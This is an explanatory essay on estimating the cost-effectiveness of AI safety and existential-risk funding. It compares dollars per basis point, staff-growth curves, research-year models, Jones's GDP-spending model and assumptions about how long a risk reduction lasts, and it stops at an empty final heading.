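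Other attempts to evaluate AI charities have also ended without a cost-effectiveness estimate. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes about 20 hours of work for Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, to estimate the cost-effectiveness of marginal donations. The work identified six organisations seeking money but found no confident way to rank them. Large funders may have private estimates, but they have little reason to publish them. A commenter in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* explained that Open Philanthropy and Longview will get their funding either way, while publishing would expose them to criticism.

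### Dollars per basis point

People who do want a number often skip the separate inputs and estimate the cost of lowering existential risk by one basis point. In the notation of the general formula, the price is:

**dollars per basis point = C ÷ (10,000 × p × [q × s − (1 − q) × h] × R)**

The invented project from the first section cost $1 billion and lowered the risk by an average of 0.0035 percentage points, or 0.35 basis points. That is about $2.9 billion per basis point.

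Few people calculate the price from those inputs. NunoSempere prefers to start from the whole AI safety community, because he finds its total effect easier to imagine than the tiny effect of one researcher. He assumes that the community has so far lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He estimates that it has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have so far worked for an average of three to seven years. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point.

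Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,700 people working for 4.6 years at $100,000 a year. They would have cost around $800 million and removed 14 basis points of risk, or about $57 million per basis point. Most of the spread comes from the assumed risk reduction, a guessed range whose upper end is 200 times its lower end. SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller, had much shorter careers and had removed more risk than he assumed. Each of those changes would lower the cost per basis point, although SoGive also thought that each person might cost more.

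The calculation includes only benefits. NunoSempere acknowledges that the community may have done harm by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become, and that people from overlapping circles helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the community removed ten basis points of risk but added eight, the net reduction would be two, and each basis point would have cost five times as much as a calculation based on the ten would show.

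### What funders and researchers have said

NunoSempere collected answers to a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum question about how much money people would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. Linch, a forum user, said $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the available grants. Another user, Khorton, said $3.5 billion, and NunoSempere said at least $70 billion. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point (0.01%).

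These people disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. One was how much a life is worth to the person living it or to a government. Charles Jones addresses this question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, noting that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a one-basis-point risk of death is worth $1,000 to each American, or roughly $340 billion to the country.

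Khorton was estimating how much it would cost to save as many lives through global health, while Linch was estimating how cheaply a donor could buy a reduction in risk. A donor choosing between AI projects needs the second kind of estimate. NunoSempere compares confusing the two to overpaying for headphones. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he could buy an excellent pair for less than $500. He suspects that this kind of confusion has inflated the value people place on existential risk projects.

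He also proposes a floor and a ceiling for what donors should be willing to pay. Both come from imagined scenarios, so they aren't evidence that projects exist at those prices. The floor assumes that the existential risk community spends all its money to bring the risk to zero, which works out at about $5.4 million per basis point. He thinks funders should readily support anything that cheap. The ceiling assumes a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and lowers the risk from 100% to zero, at about $3 billion per basis point.

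Vasco Grilo has collected the minimum standards that various funders and researchers set for existential risk projects. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective* gives their median as a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, which works out to about $460 million per basis point (10⁻⁴) of risk reduction.

A newer figure comes from Impact List, a project that ranks people by the good their donations do. It assumes that AI safety work costs $1.2 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk, or $120 million per basis point. A commenter thought this agreed fairly well with earlier papers on food supplies after a catastrophe, which gave a median cost of $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction, or $250 million per basis point, at the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety. A factor of two is close for estimates of this kind,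 although both rest on judgement.

Impact List also shows how relative judgements can produce an absolute price, a step that Founders Pledge doesn't take. For work on food supplies in a disaster, it started from another researcher's estimate of $260 million per basis point for a pilot programme. It tripled that price for a marginal donation to an organisation in the field, then doubled the result for strong work across a broader category, giving about $1.6 billion. The same commenter objected to the tripling, arguing that an organisation with so little money should have better opportunities than the modelled programme. An error in the starting figure or either multiplier changes the final price by the same proportion.

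NunoSempere lists the megaproject in Rethink Priorities' 2023 model as a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8–20 billion and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. That looks like an arithmetic error. If the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it is 60 basis points, and the cost is about $130–330 million per basis point.

Even the corrected range is probably too low, because the model's output implied that spending $18 billion would reduce risk by an average of only about 0.035 percentage points. That is roughly $5 billion per basis point, which would put the megaproject's cost per unit of risk reduction at about eleven times Grilo's median bar.

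### From basis points to present lives

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If extinction would kill all of them, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 830,000 lives in expectation. At $460 million per basis point, saving each life costs about $550. This estimate gives no value to future generations.

GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for an average of $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with malaria medication, $4,500 with vaccination incentives and $5,500 with bednets, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. A project that cost $460 million per basis point of risk reduction would save present lives for a sixth to a tenth of those amounts. The costs would be equal at $2.9 billion to $4.6 billion per basis point, depending on the charity. Some of the cost figures collected so far fall below this range and others above it.

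| Estimate | Price per basis point | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's floor | $5.4 million | $7 |
| NunoSempere's model of the AI safety community | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | $2 to $1,500 |
| Linch, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | $120 to $1,200 |
| Impact List, AI safety | $120 million | $145 |
| 2023 megaproject, if 0.6% is the absolute reduction | $130–330 million | $160–400 |
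| Grilo's median bar | $460 million | $550 |
| NunoSempere's ceiling | $3 billion | $3,600 |
| Khorton, 2021 | $3.5 billion | $4,200 |
| 2023 megaproject, from the model's output | $5 billion | $6,000 |
| Cotra | $20 billion | $24,000 |

GiveWell's charities mainly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive today has perhaps 40 years left. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore narrows the advantage at Grilo's median from 6–10 times to about 4–7 times. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an earlier estimate that counts only present people, adds that preventing a later extinction would be somewhat less cost-effective, because populations are ageing and fewer years of life would be saved. It also concludes that the result depends heavily on the assumed reduction in risk.

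The cost per life also needs correcting because Grilo's bar covers all existential risk, not just extinction risk. If half of existential risk is extinction risk and the other half would kill no one alive today, the cost per life doubles to about $1,100.

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that the standard cost-benefit analysis governments use justifies preventing catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. This test is much easier to pass than beating GiveWell, because a government that values a life at $10 million should accept almost any price in the table, while a donor who could save a child for $4,000 has better alternatives.

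At $5 billion per basis point of risk reduction, the megaproject costs slightly more per present life saved than GiveWell's bednet programme, yet the 2023 tool scored it at seven times GiveWell's funding bar. That high score depends on the tool's thousand-year cutoff. Counting only the roughly 40 years each present person has left would cut the score from 154 DALYs per $1,000 to about 6, well below the bar of 21.

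### What a single price leaves out

A funder's bar is the highest price it is willing to pay, and it does not measure what past grants achieved. When a Rethink Priorities researcher estimated the food pilot at $260 million per basis point, she noted that it would meet the organisation's bar of $500 million. But she had spent only about 10 hours on the first version and another 5 to 10 revising it, and her 70% confidence interval ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, which is more than five times the bar.

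Funders also tend to approve the projects that look most cost-effective, and some look that way only because the evaluator made a mistake. The true price of a funded project is therefore likely to be higher than estimated. Collecting more funders' bars doesn't solve this problem, because people base their figures on one another's. Thomas Kwa, for example, derived his own unpublished prices by working backwards from Linch's answer. If many funders do the same, the median of their bars partly reflects their influence on each other.

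Donors also need to know whether a cost estimate is average or marginal. GiveWell illustrates the difference with a hypothetical campaign to distribute malaria nets. The first $1 million protects the areas with the most malaria, at $5,000 per life saved, and the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, at $8,000 per life saved. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

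NunoSempere calculates an average price for AI safety by dividing the community's past costs by its past effect. He suggests that money for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, does at least as well as that average because the programme selects unusually talented people. This may be right, but the value of a new donation also depends on whether the best candidates already have funding. NunoSempere points out that one more billionaire could pay for all the plausible technical research, after which his price would be out of date.

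The estimate for the three-billionth dollar is marginal, which makes it more useful to a donor, but it assumed that the world would spend only $3 billion on AI safety. The commenter who cited it expects the total to be far higher. If so, the next dollar should buy less risk reduction than the estimate implies.

Two projects with the same cost per basis point can also differ greatly in their risk of doing harm. At $500 million per basis point, a $50 million grant removes a tenth of a basis point of risk on average. That average could come from a 10% chance of removing one basis point and no chance of doing harm, or from a 30% chance of removing one and a 20% chance of adding one. A donor who cares only about expected value would be indifferent between them, but a donor averse to causing harm would want to know which one they were funding.

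Even the amount of spending that a cost estimate covers can be unclear. In a discussion of a model of work with powerful institutions, a reader first took the result to be 100 basis points per $1 billion, or $10 million per basis point. The reader then wondered whether the spending would continue for a century, which would raise the cost to $1 billion per basis point. One of the model's developers confirmed the first interpretation, explaining that each estimate covered a single commitment of $100 million and its effects over 100 years. The developer also warned against relying on the absolute numbers.

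## Estimates built from research staff and spending

A modeller can avoid guessing one project's chance of success by drawing a curve for the whole field. The curve relates total effort, in people or dollars, to the remaining risk. Its slope shows how much risk one more person or dollar removes. The slope combines the chance and size of both good and bad effects, so the modeller guesses one number instead of four.

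### Seven per cent for each doubling

One such curve assumes that AI risk falls by 7% each time the number of safety staff doubles. The figure appears only in a comment below Hazem (2026), *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, a post by a first-year university student who was choosing between a career in AI safety and donating money from a business. In the post itself, Hazem uses 5% as the default and says nobody has measured the true value.

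Hazem found the method in the comments on Taylor's (2022) earlier estimate, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. Taylor divided the chance that alignment researchers avert disaster by the number of researchers. A commenter objected that an extra researcher should achieve less than the average one, because 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. The commenter suggested spreading the benefit over successive doublings of effort, and described what would follow if a doubling removed 5–10% of the risk. The 7% comes from the middle of that range, which the commenter offered only as an illustration.

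With N people in the field and a current risk of R, the curve gives:

**risk removed by one more person ≈ 0.105 × R ÷ N**

The 0.105 is −ln(0.93) ÷ ln(2), which converts a 7% fall in risk per doubling of staff into a rate per person. With 1,000 staff and a 10% risk, one more person lowers the risk by about 0.00105 percentage points, or 0.1 basis points. The next thousand people together lower it from 10% to 9.3%, an average of 0.07 basis points each, because later recruits reduce the risk less than earlier ones.

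If all of the 10% is extinction risk, reducing it by 0.1 basis points saves about 87,000 present lives in expectation. Ten years of one person's work might cost $1.5 million, or about $14 million per basis point. That is lower than almost all the published figures in the previous section.

On the same curve, halving the risk from 10% to 5% would require the field to double about nine and a half times, from a thousand people to roughly 750,000. The curve also implies that the risk would be about 21% if only one person worked on safety, and so that the existing thousand have already removed half of it. The commenter proposed the method only for "some range" of effort, and a model that uses it to estimate the effect of one extra person relies on the curve only near the field's present size.

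### How many people already work on AI safety

Hazem cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time staff at 113 organisations, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in other roles. An April 2026 reply to *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* put the field at around 2,000 people. Growth can't explain much of the gap, because the technical side was growing at about 21% a year. The two figures probably use different definitions of who works in the field.

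The table shows how many basis points one more person removes if the current risk is 10%.

| People in the field | 5% per doubling | 7% per doubling | 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1,100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Using the 2026 staff count instead of the 2025 one nearly halves the estimated value of a recruit. The reply to *Estimates of the expected utility gain* followed a question about whether most safety researchers actually work on product safety. If half the staff do work unrelated to extinction, the relevant staff count (N) is half as large, and a recruit who does relevant work is worth twice as much.

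The estimate also depends on whether effort means staff or accumulated work. The original commenter meant accumulated work, adjusted for quality, and so does Hazem's post, although his comment about the 7% refers to staff. He puts the field's total at roughly 15,000 researcher-years. One more researcher-year would then lower a 10% risk by only 0.007 basis points, so a recruit would have to stay for 15 years to achieve the 0.1 basis point reduction estimated from headcount.

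### From a recruit to a donation

Hazem uses the curve to convert a research career into an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities. He assumes that someone who graduates in 2029 has 3.6 years before AI ends the career, either by solving the problem or by causing a catastrophe. New researchers produce less than experienced ones, so he counts those years as 1.7, based on a study of Norwegian universities in which the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the output. He multiplies by 30% because someone else might have taken the job, and assumes a 0.75% risk and 90 billion present and future people at stake. At $4,000 per life, he values the career at $13.6 million.

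With the 5% default, the inputs in Hazem's post multiply out to about $7 million, half the published result. The spreadsheet may contain settings that the post doesn't describe, possibly including the 7%. That figure would fit some of his sensitivity results better than 5% does, but it would explain only part of the gap. Hazem attributed the 0.75% risk to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Hazem couldn't say where his number had come from, and he now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

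The model also left out the possibility that safety research backfires. Michael Dickens called this its biggest omission, because he thinks much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested a 90% chance that doubling the staff lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, which would reduce the value of a recruit by only a fifth. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive, since even useless work does harm by distracting people. If he is right, the chance of a good effect matters far more than the choice between 5% and 10%.

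### Other curves

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* compares several curves for how existential risk falls as the AI safety workforce grows. In its main model, returns diminish logarithmically, and a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. With 350 people, apparently the size of the field at the time, an extra career averts 49 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe), or about half a basis point. The same formula gives 16 microdooms with 1,100 people and nine with 2,000.

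A second model assumes constant returns. Growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by ten percentage points, so each extra person averts about ten microdooms. This matches, by coincidence, the 0.1 basis points from the 7% curve at 1,000 staff.

A third model assumes that 10% of people have 90% of the impact. In it, the average person in the field averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31. Taylor thought people deciding whether to enter should expect the average, because they can't yet know where they will fall. Another commenter on Taylor's post disagreed, arguing that a publication record or a place on a leading doctoral programme is already some evidence of where they will.

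All three models assume that extra people always help a little. A critic of the doubling method doubted that anyone could know the shape of the returns curve. As the critic's example, someone might think that Chris Olah, a well-known safety researcher, is a hundred times better than anyone else and could never solve the problem alone, but that a whole organisation of people like him could. On this view, returns increase until the organisation is large enough, so adding people at today's size could have almost no benefit even if a much larger field would succeed.

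### Counting research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field. The models estimate only how much research a programme produces, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is in effect a year's work by a research scientist of standard ability on adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop people from fooling AI systems with manipulated inputs. Other work is weighted up or down by the type of researcher (such as a scientist or a student), the person's ability, and the relevance of the topic.

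The benefit of a programme is the expected number of QARYs with it minus the number without it. Suppose a course leads two students into research careers they wouldn't otherwise have had. Each starts in five years and works for ten, an hour of their work is worth half an hour of a scientist's, and their topic is 80% as relevant as robustness. That makes 2 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 8 QARYs.

CAIS then discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, which reduces the 8 QARYs to about 1.2. It applies the discount because new research topics often grow exponentially, so early work can shape a field while it is still tiny. Other people expect the most useful work to depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year would value a research year eight years from now about 26 times as highly as CAIS does, and would favour student programmes much more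 strongly.

CAIS publishes the definitions and values of its parameters in a spreadsheet. The main results for actual programmes were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars, a course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| A student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
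| Trojan Detection Challenge, a research competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event comes out 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas, at $35 per research year. That is too little to employ a researcher for a year, so the costs in the table must cover only the programmes, while universities and companies pay the salaries. If a research year costs someone else $150,000, including that money would cut the student group from 140 QARYs per $1 million to about six and the social event from 29,000 to about seven, removing most of the differences near the top of the table.

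CAIS did not estimate risk reduction because doing so would take strong assumptions about how research changes the final outcome. Evidence on how many people a workshop influences and what they go on to study is easier to find and arrives sooner. As a result, the models assign no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and they leave out threshold effects like the one in the Olah example. They also leave out the possibility that research backfires. A year of work on a topic with a relevance of 0.5 counts as half a good year, even if the topic mainly helps companies sell riskier systems.

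To compare these programmes with health or animal work, a donor also needs to estimate how much each QARY reduces extinction risk. Assuming extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of 8.3 billion people, the student group would match GiveWell's bar in the 2023 tool, 21 DALYs per $1,000, if each QARY lowered the risk by one in 2.2 billion. Atlas would need a reduction of one in 74 million per QARY. To match the tool's figure for chicken campaigns, the student group would need one in 65 million and Atlas one in 2.2 million.

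With 15,000 accumulated researcher-years and a 10% risk, the 7% curve implies that each further year of work lowers the absolute risk by one in 1.4 million. Every programme in the table then beats both benchmarks. If the risk is 1%, the reduction is one in 14 million, and Atlas beats the GiveWell benchmark but not the chicken benchmark. The thresholds look easy to meet, but nobody has evidence that can distinguish a research year that lowers the risk by one in two billion from one that lowers it by a thousandth as much or raises it slightly.

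### Jones's model of national spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve for money instead of people. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower the risk. His representative person chooses spending x to maximise:

**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y**

Income y goes either to consumption c or to mitigation x, and u is the satisfaction that consumption brings. The second term is the value of the person's remaining life, V, multiplied by a discount for time, β, and by the chance of surviving. The risk of extinction depends on spending:

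**δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)**

Here δ₀ is the risk without any mitigation, and φ is the share of it that money could ever remove. Effectiveness, α, determines how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on mitigation.

In the baseline, the risk is 1%, spending could remove half of it, and ξ is 50%. In Jones's slides from August 2025, this means that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline also values a life at $10 million, places the danger ten years away, and gives no weight to future generations. The optimal policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

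Since all the inputs are uncertain, Jones also runs 10 million simulations, drawing values uniformly from wide ranges: 0–2% for the initial risk, 0–100% for the removable share, 0–99% for ξ, $5–15 million for the value of a life, and 5–20 years for the time available.

| Simulation | Average optimal share of GDP | Runs with at least 1% | Runs with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value on future generations | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
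| One future generation the size of today's | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Initial risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

The first row supports his best-known conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases even if future generations are given no weight.

### When mitigation doesn't work

The optimum depends on effectiveness in an unusual way. The 20%, 50% and 80% rows below are Jones's results, and the other two come from solving his equation with the other baseline values unchanged.

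| Removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) | Optimal share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 16% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 15.8% |
| 80% | 12.5% |

The optimal amount of spending is slightly lower when spending is very effective, because society needs less of it. If effectiveness is below about 15%, the optimal amount is zero, because even the first dollar spent produces less than a dollar of benefit.

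Jones's range of 0–99% puts only 15% of the draws below that threshold. It assumes that spending a year's GDP is as likely to remove 50–60% of the removable risk as 0–10%, so it is less neutral than it looks. Someone who has no idea of the right order of magnitude might instead spread the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 99%, which would put about 73% of them below the threshold. Jones offers no evidence for either distribution, and his slides list the effectiveness of mitigation as the missing part of the simple argument for spending.

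The baseline spending also costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' income, or $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. It lowers the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the risk equation counts ten years of spending, while the objective subtracts only one year of lost consumption.

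If the objective counts all ten years, optimal spending in the baseline is zero, and it becomes positive only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, which is around the median in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the optimum is about 8% of GDP a year. With a 1% risk and one future generation valued as in his model, it is about 2.6% of GDP. A rough calculation suggests that optimal spending would be above zero in only about 15% of the draws in his main simulation. Spending more than 1% of GDP can therefore still be justified for people who accept the surveyed risk or care about future generations, but not in most of the cases Jones considered.

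### Later versions and replies

The main result changed little between versions of the paper. Jones used the same 15.8% baseline in the January 2025 draft as in the March version, but described spending 1.8% of GDP as "likely optimal" in January and only as something that "could be optimal" in March. The paper later became a chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The chapter's abstract extends the period in which the danger could arrive from one decade to "the next decade or two" and keeps the conclusion about 1% of GDP.

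In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) calls the paper's central message "incontrovertible" but points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. She suggests that each national government could pay on behalf of its citizens, in proportion to its GDP. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls the paper "admirably bold" in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* while stressing the huge uncertainty about its parameters. He thinks economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data.

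A related model gives an even larger number. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at some of the lowest expert estimates of that risk. But they compare a risky future with one in which the payment eliminates the risk, so their result is the most society should pay for a complete solution and doesn't show that one is available.

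### Why this doesn't rank a donation

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post about Jones's paper, objected that the same money spent on global health would save orders of magnitude more lives, with near certainty.

Under Jones's baseline, the objection is correct. If every dollar reduced risk as much as the first dollars do, removing one basis point of risk would cost the United States about $830 billion. Even if that protected everyone in the world, it would cost about $1 million per life saved among people alive today, or 250 times the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a child. But the 7% curve, with the same 1% risk, 1,000 staff and $1.5 million per recruit, gives about $170 per life. Whether a donor should fund researchers or bednets therefore depends on which curve they believe.

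Much of the difference comes from the shape of the curves. In the 7% model, the first few people in a small field achieve much more than later ones, so adding people to a neglected field is very cost-effective. Jones's curve is almost straight at low levels of spending, so a dollar in the first million achieves about as much as a dollar later in the first billion, and today's tiny budgets bring no special advantage. This hardly matters for a study of spending in the trillions, but it determines the estimated value of a marginal donation.

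Jones's "mitigation" also includes measures that donors cannot buy. The 4% of GDP that he says the United States "spent" on Covid was lost economic activity, and his slides suggest slowing AI development or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, either of which a government could require. If most of the effectiveness in ξ comes from such measures, the model could be right about national policy and still be almost useless for evaluating a grant to an alignment laboratory.

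## How long a reduction in risk is assumed to last

A curve for staff or spending gives the amount of risk that a donation removes. To value that reduction, a modeller must also decide how long the project keeps the yearly risk down and how long the value of survival keeps accumulating afterwards. People call both of these persistence, but one can be long when the other is short. If the danger passes within ten years, a project that lowers the risk for only those ten years can protect an enormous future. Even a permanent reduction may protect very little if some other catastrophe is always likely to happen soon.

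### Thorstad's result

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, asks what a reduction in risk is worth if the danger never goes away. Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the value v. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is:

**V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r**

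Now a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, this century and the ones that follow are together worth v ÷ r in expectation. The project's value is the extra chance multiplied by that sum:

**gain = fr × v ÷ r = fv**

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects cancel out. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

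A century of life for eight billion people is 800 billion DALYs, so a tenth of it would justify spending about $3.8 trillion at GiveWell's funding bar in the 2023 tool. The result undermines the claim that reducing risk is astronomically valuable, but a cheap and effective project could easily still be cost-effective. However, f is a fraction of all extinction risk, so if AI accounts for half of the total, a project that removes a tenth of AI risk has an f of only 5%.

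Assuming a high risk in every century lowers a project's estimated value more if the project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk than if it removes a share of the risk. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if the risk is 2% per century, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

All this assumes that the project's effect ends with the century. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries if the cut lasts one century, 0.35 if it lasts five, and 0.56 if it is permanent. A permanent effect is therefore worth more than five times as much, but the total remains modest because humanity still can't expect to last long.

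### If the danger passes

Many people who argue for reducing existential risk don't expect it to stay constant. Future Matters, a newsletter about improving the long-term future, names Toby Ord and Carl Shulman among the prominent thinkers who expect the risk to fall almost to zero if humanity gets through the next few centuries. This view, called the time of perils hypothesis, makes a high risk now compatible with a vast future.

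Let the risk be r this century and a lower figure, ℓ, in every century after it. The project still raises the chance of surviving this century by fr, but survival is now worth v ÷ ℓ:

**gain = fr × v ÷ ℓ**

With f = 10%, r = 20% and ℓ = 1%, the gain is two centuries, twenty times the gain under constant risk. The case for the project is now stronger if present risk is higher and weaker if risk in later centuries is higher.

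The table applies the same 10% cut to a 20% risk this century and varies only what happens next.

| Risk per century after this one | Gain in centuries |
|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0.1 |
| 20% for nine more centuries, then 1% | 0.35 |
| 1%, but back to 20% every tenth century | 0.7 |
| 20% for one more century, then 1% | 1.6 |
| Halves each century until it reaches 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
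| 0.01% | 200 |

Every row assumes the same project and the same effect on this century's risk. Compared with constant risk, a time of perils makes the project much more valuable only if the period is short and real safety follows. If the period lasts ten centuries, humanity will probably die out before it ends, and most of the added value disappears.

For alignment, the usual story is that AI is a large part of the present danger and that an aligned, highly capable AI would then help humanity deal with the other threats. Rethink Priorities argues that this story needs so many uncertain premises that betting on it may amount to fanaticism. The value of alignment work also depends on other threats, such as nuclear war. It is much lower if a nuclear war is coming anyway, and much higher if aligned AI would make one less likely.

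A long chain of premises makes the story less likely, but it may not lower the expected value by enough to matter. Ten premises that are each 80% likely leave a probability of about 11%. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 1% per century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%, the expected gain is 0.29 centuries, nearly three times the constant-risk figure. If the risk could instead fall to 0.01%, the gain is about 20 centuries, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely scenario. Someone who maximises expected value will still act mainly on that scenario, which is why critics call the reasoning fanatical and not just optimistic.

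### Rethink Priorities' other trajectories

Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities treats the time of perils as one possibility among several. It extends Ord's model with more complicated patterns of risk, different durations for a project's effect, and different ways for the value of each year to grow. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, the main finding is that the value of reducing risk varies considerably between scenarios and is astronomical only under a few assumptions. Nobody should be very confident in any one estimate, because it is too uncertain which scenario is right.

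This finding depends partly on an assumption that a reader noticed in the notebook accompanying the report. The yearly risk there apparently never drops below 0.01%, even after the time of perils. That is about 1% per century, the same as ℓ in the example above. At that rate, humanity has only a 1 in 10⁴³ chance of lasting another million years, so million-year futures add almost nothing to the expected value, however many people might live in them. A modeller who gave even a small probability to a much lower floor could get a far larger expected value. A much lower floor is itself a special assumption, so astronomical value would still require one, but the notebook's setting rules out such value from the start.

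### A thousand years on Earth

In its 2023 model, Rethink Priorities assumes that a project can raise or lower the risk for a few decades but never permanently. Users can enter their own yearly extinction risks for different eras over the coming millennia. By default the model stops counting in 3023, and until then the Earth's capacity limits the population.

The cutoff strongly affects how alignment compares with other causes. The AI misalignment megaproject scored 154 DALYs per $1,000, or roughly 0.154 for each future year the model counted. The per-year figure is approximate because it leaves out lesser catastrophes and assumes that the population stays at today's level and almost certainly survives until the cutoff.

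| Years of human life that survival secures | Megaproject, DALYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 6 |
| 100 | 15 |
| 136 | 21 (equal to GiveWell's bar) |
| 500 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 154 |
| 4,670 | 719 (equal to chicken campaigns) |

A risk-neutral donor who counts only the next century would therefore choose health charities at GiveWell's bar over the megaproject, but would choose the megaproject if they counted two centuries. Extending the horizon alone would rank it above chicken campaigns only if the donor counted 4,670 years. These are expected years, so later risks reduce their number. If the yearly risk stays above about 0.02%, survivors on Earth can't expect to last that long, and the megaproject ranks below chicken campaigns however distant the cutoff.

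### Why two inputs take over

Extending the horizon far enough also lets people leave the Earth. The model then has settlers spread outwards at a constant speed, and the total number of years lived depends on four quantities:

**years lived ∝ density of habitable systems × people per system × speed³ × time⁴**

Speed is cubed because the settled region is a sphere, and time is raised to the fourth power because the model adds up the population over all the years. At 1% of the speed of light, settlers get 100 light years from Earth in 10,000 years. At 10%, they get 1,000 light years in the same time and occupy a region a thousand times as large.

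Multiplying the density of systems or the number of people in each by ten raises the value of survival tenfold. Multiplying the speed by ten raises it a thousandfold, and multiplying the time until extinction by ten raises it ten-thousandfold. Guesses about speed and time until extinction also range over many orders of magnitude. Rethink Priorities found that these two inputs mattered most, and that allowing for fast expansion made the expected value extremely high almost regardless of how unlikely that expansion was. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of expanding a thousand times faster multiplies the expected value by about a thousand.

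Rethink Priorities adds that other factors, such as the value of individual lives, make little difference. This holds as long as people's guesses about those factors differ by much less than their guesses about survival time. It fails for someone who expects digital minds, because replacing ten billion people per star with a quintillion digital minds multiplies the total by a hundred million, which is the same effect as a hundredfold increase in survival time.

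Settlement also changes Thorstad's calculations. With a fixed population, cutting the later risk to a tenth makes survival ten times as valuable. If the population grows with the cube of time, the same cut makes survival 10,000 times as valuable. With this growth, the value of a given percentage cut in this century's risk also depends on the level of constant risk, which cancels out when the population is fixed. When risks are fairly low, doubling the assumed risk in every century reduces the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk to about an eighth, because most of the value lies in distant centuries that humanity is then much less likely to reach.

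### The longer future in the 2026 model

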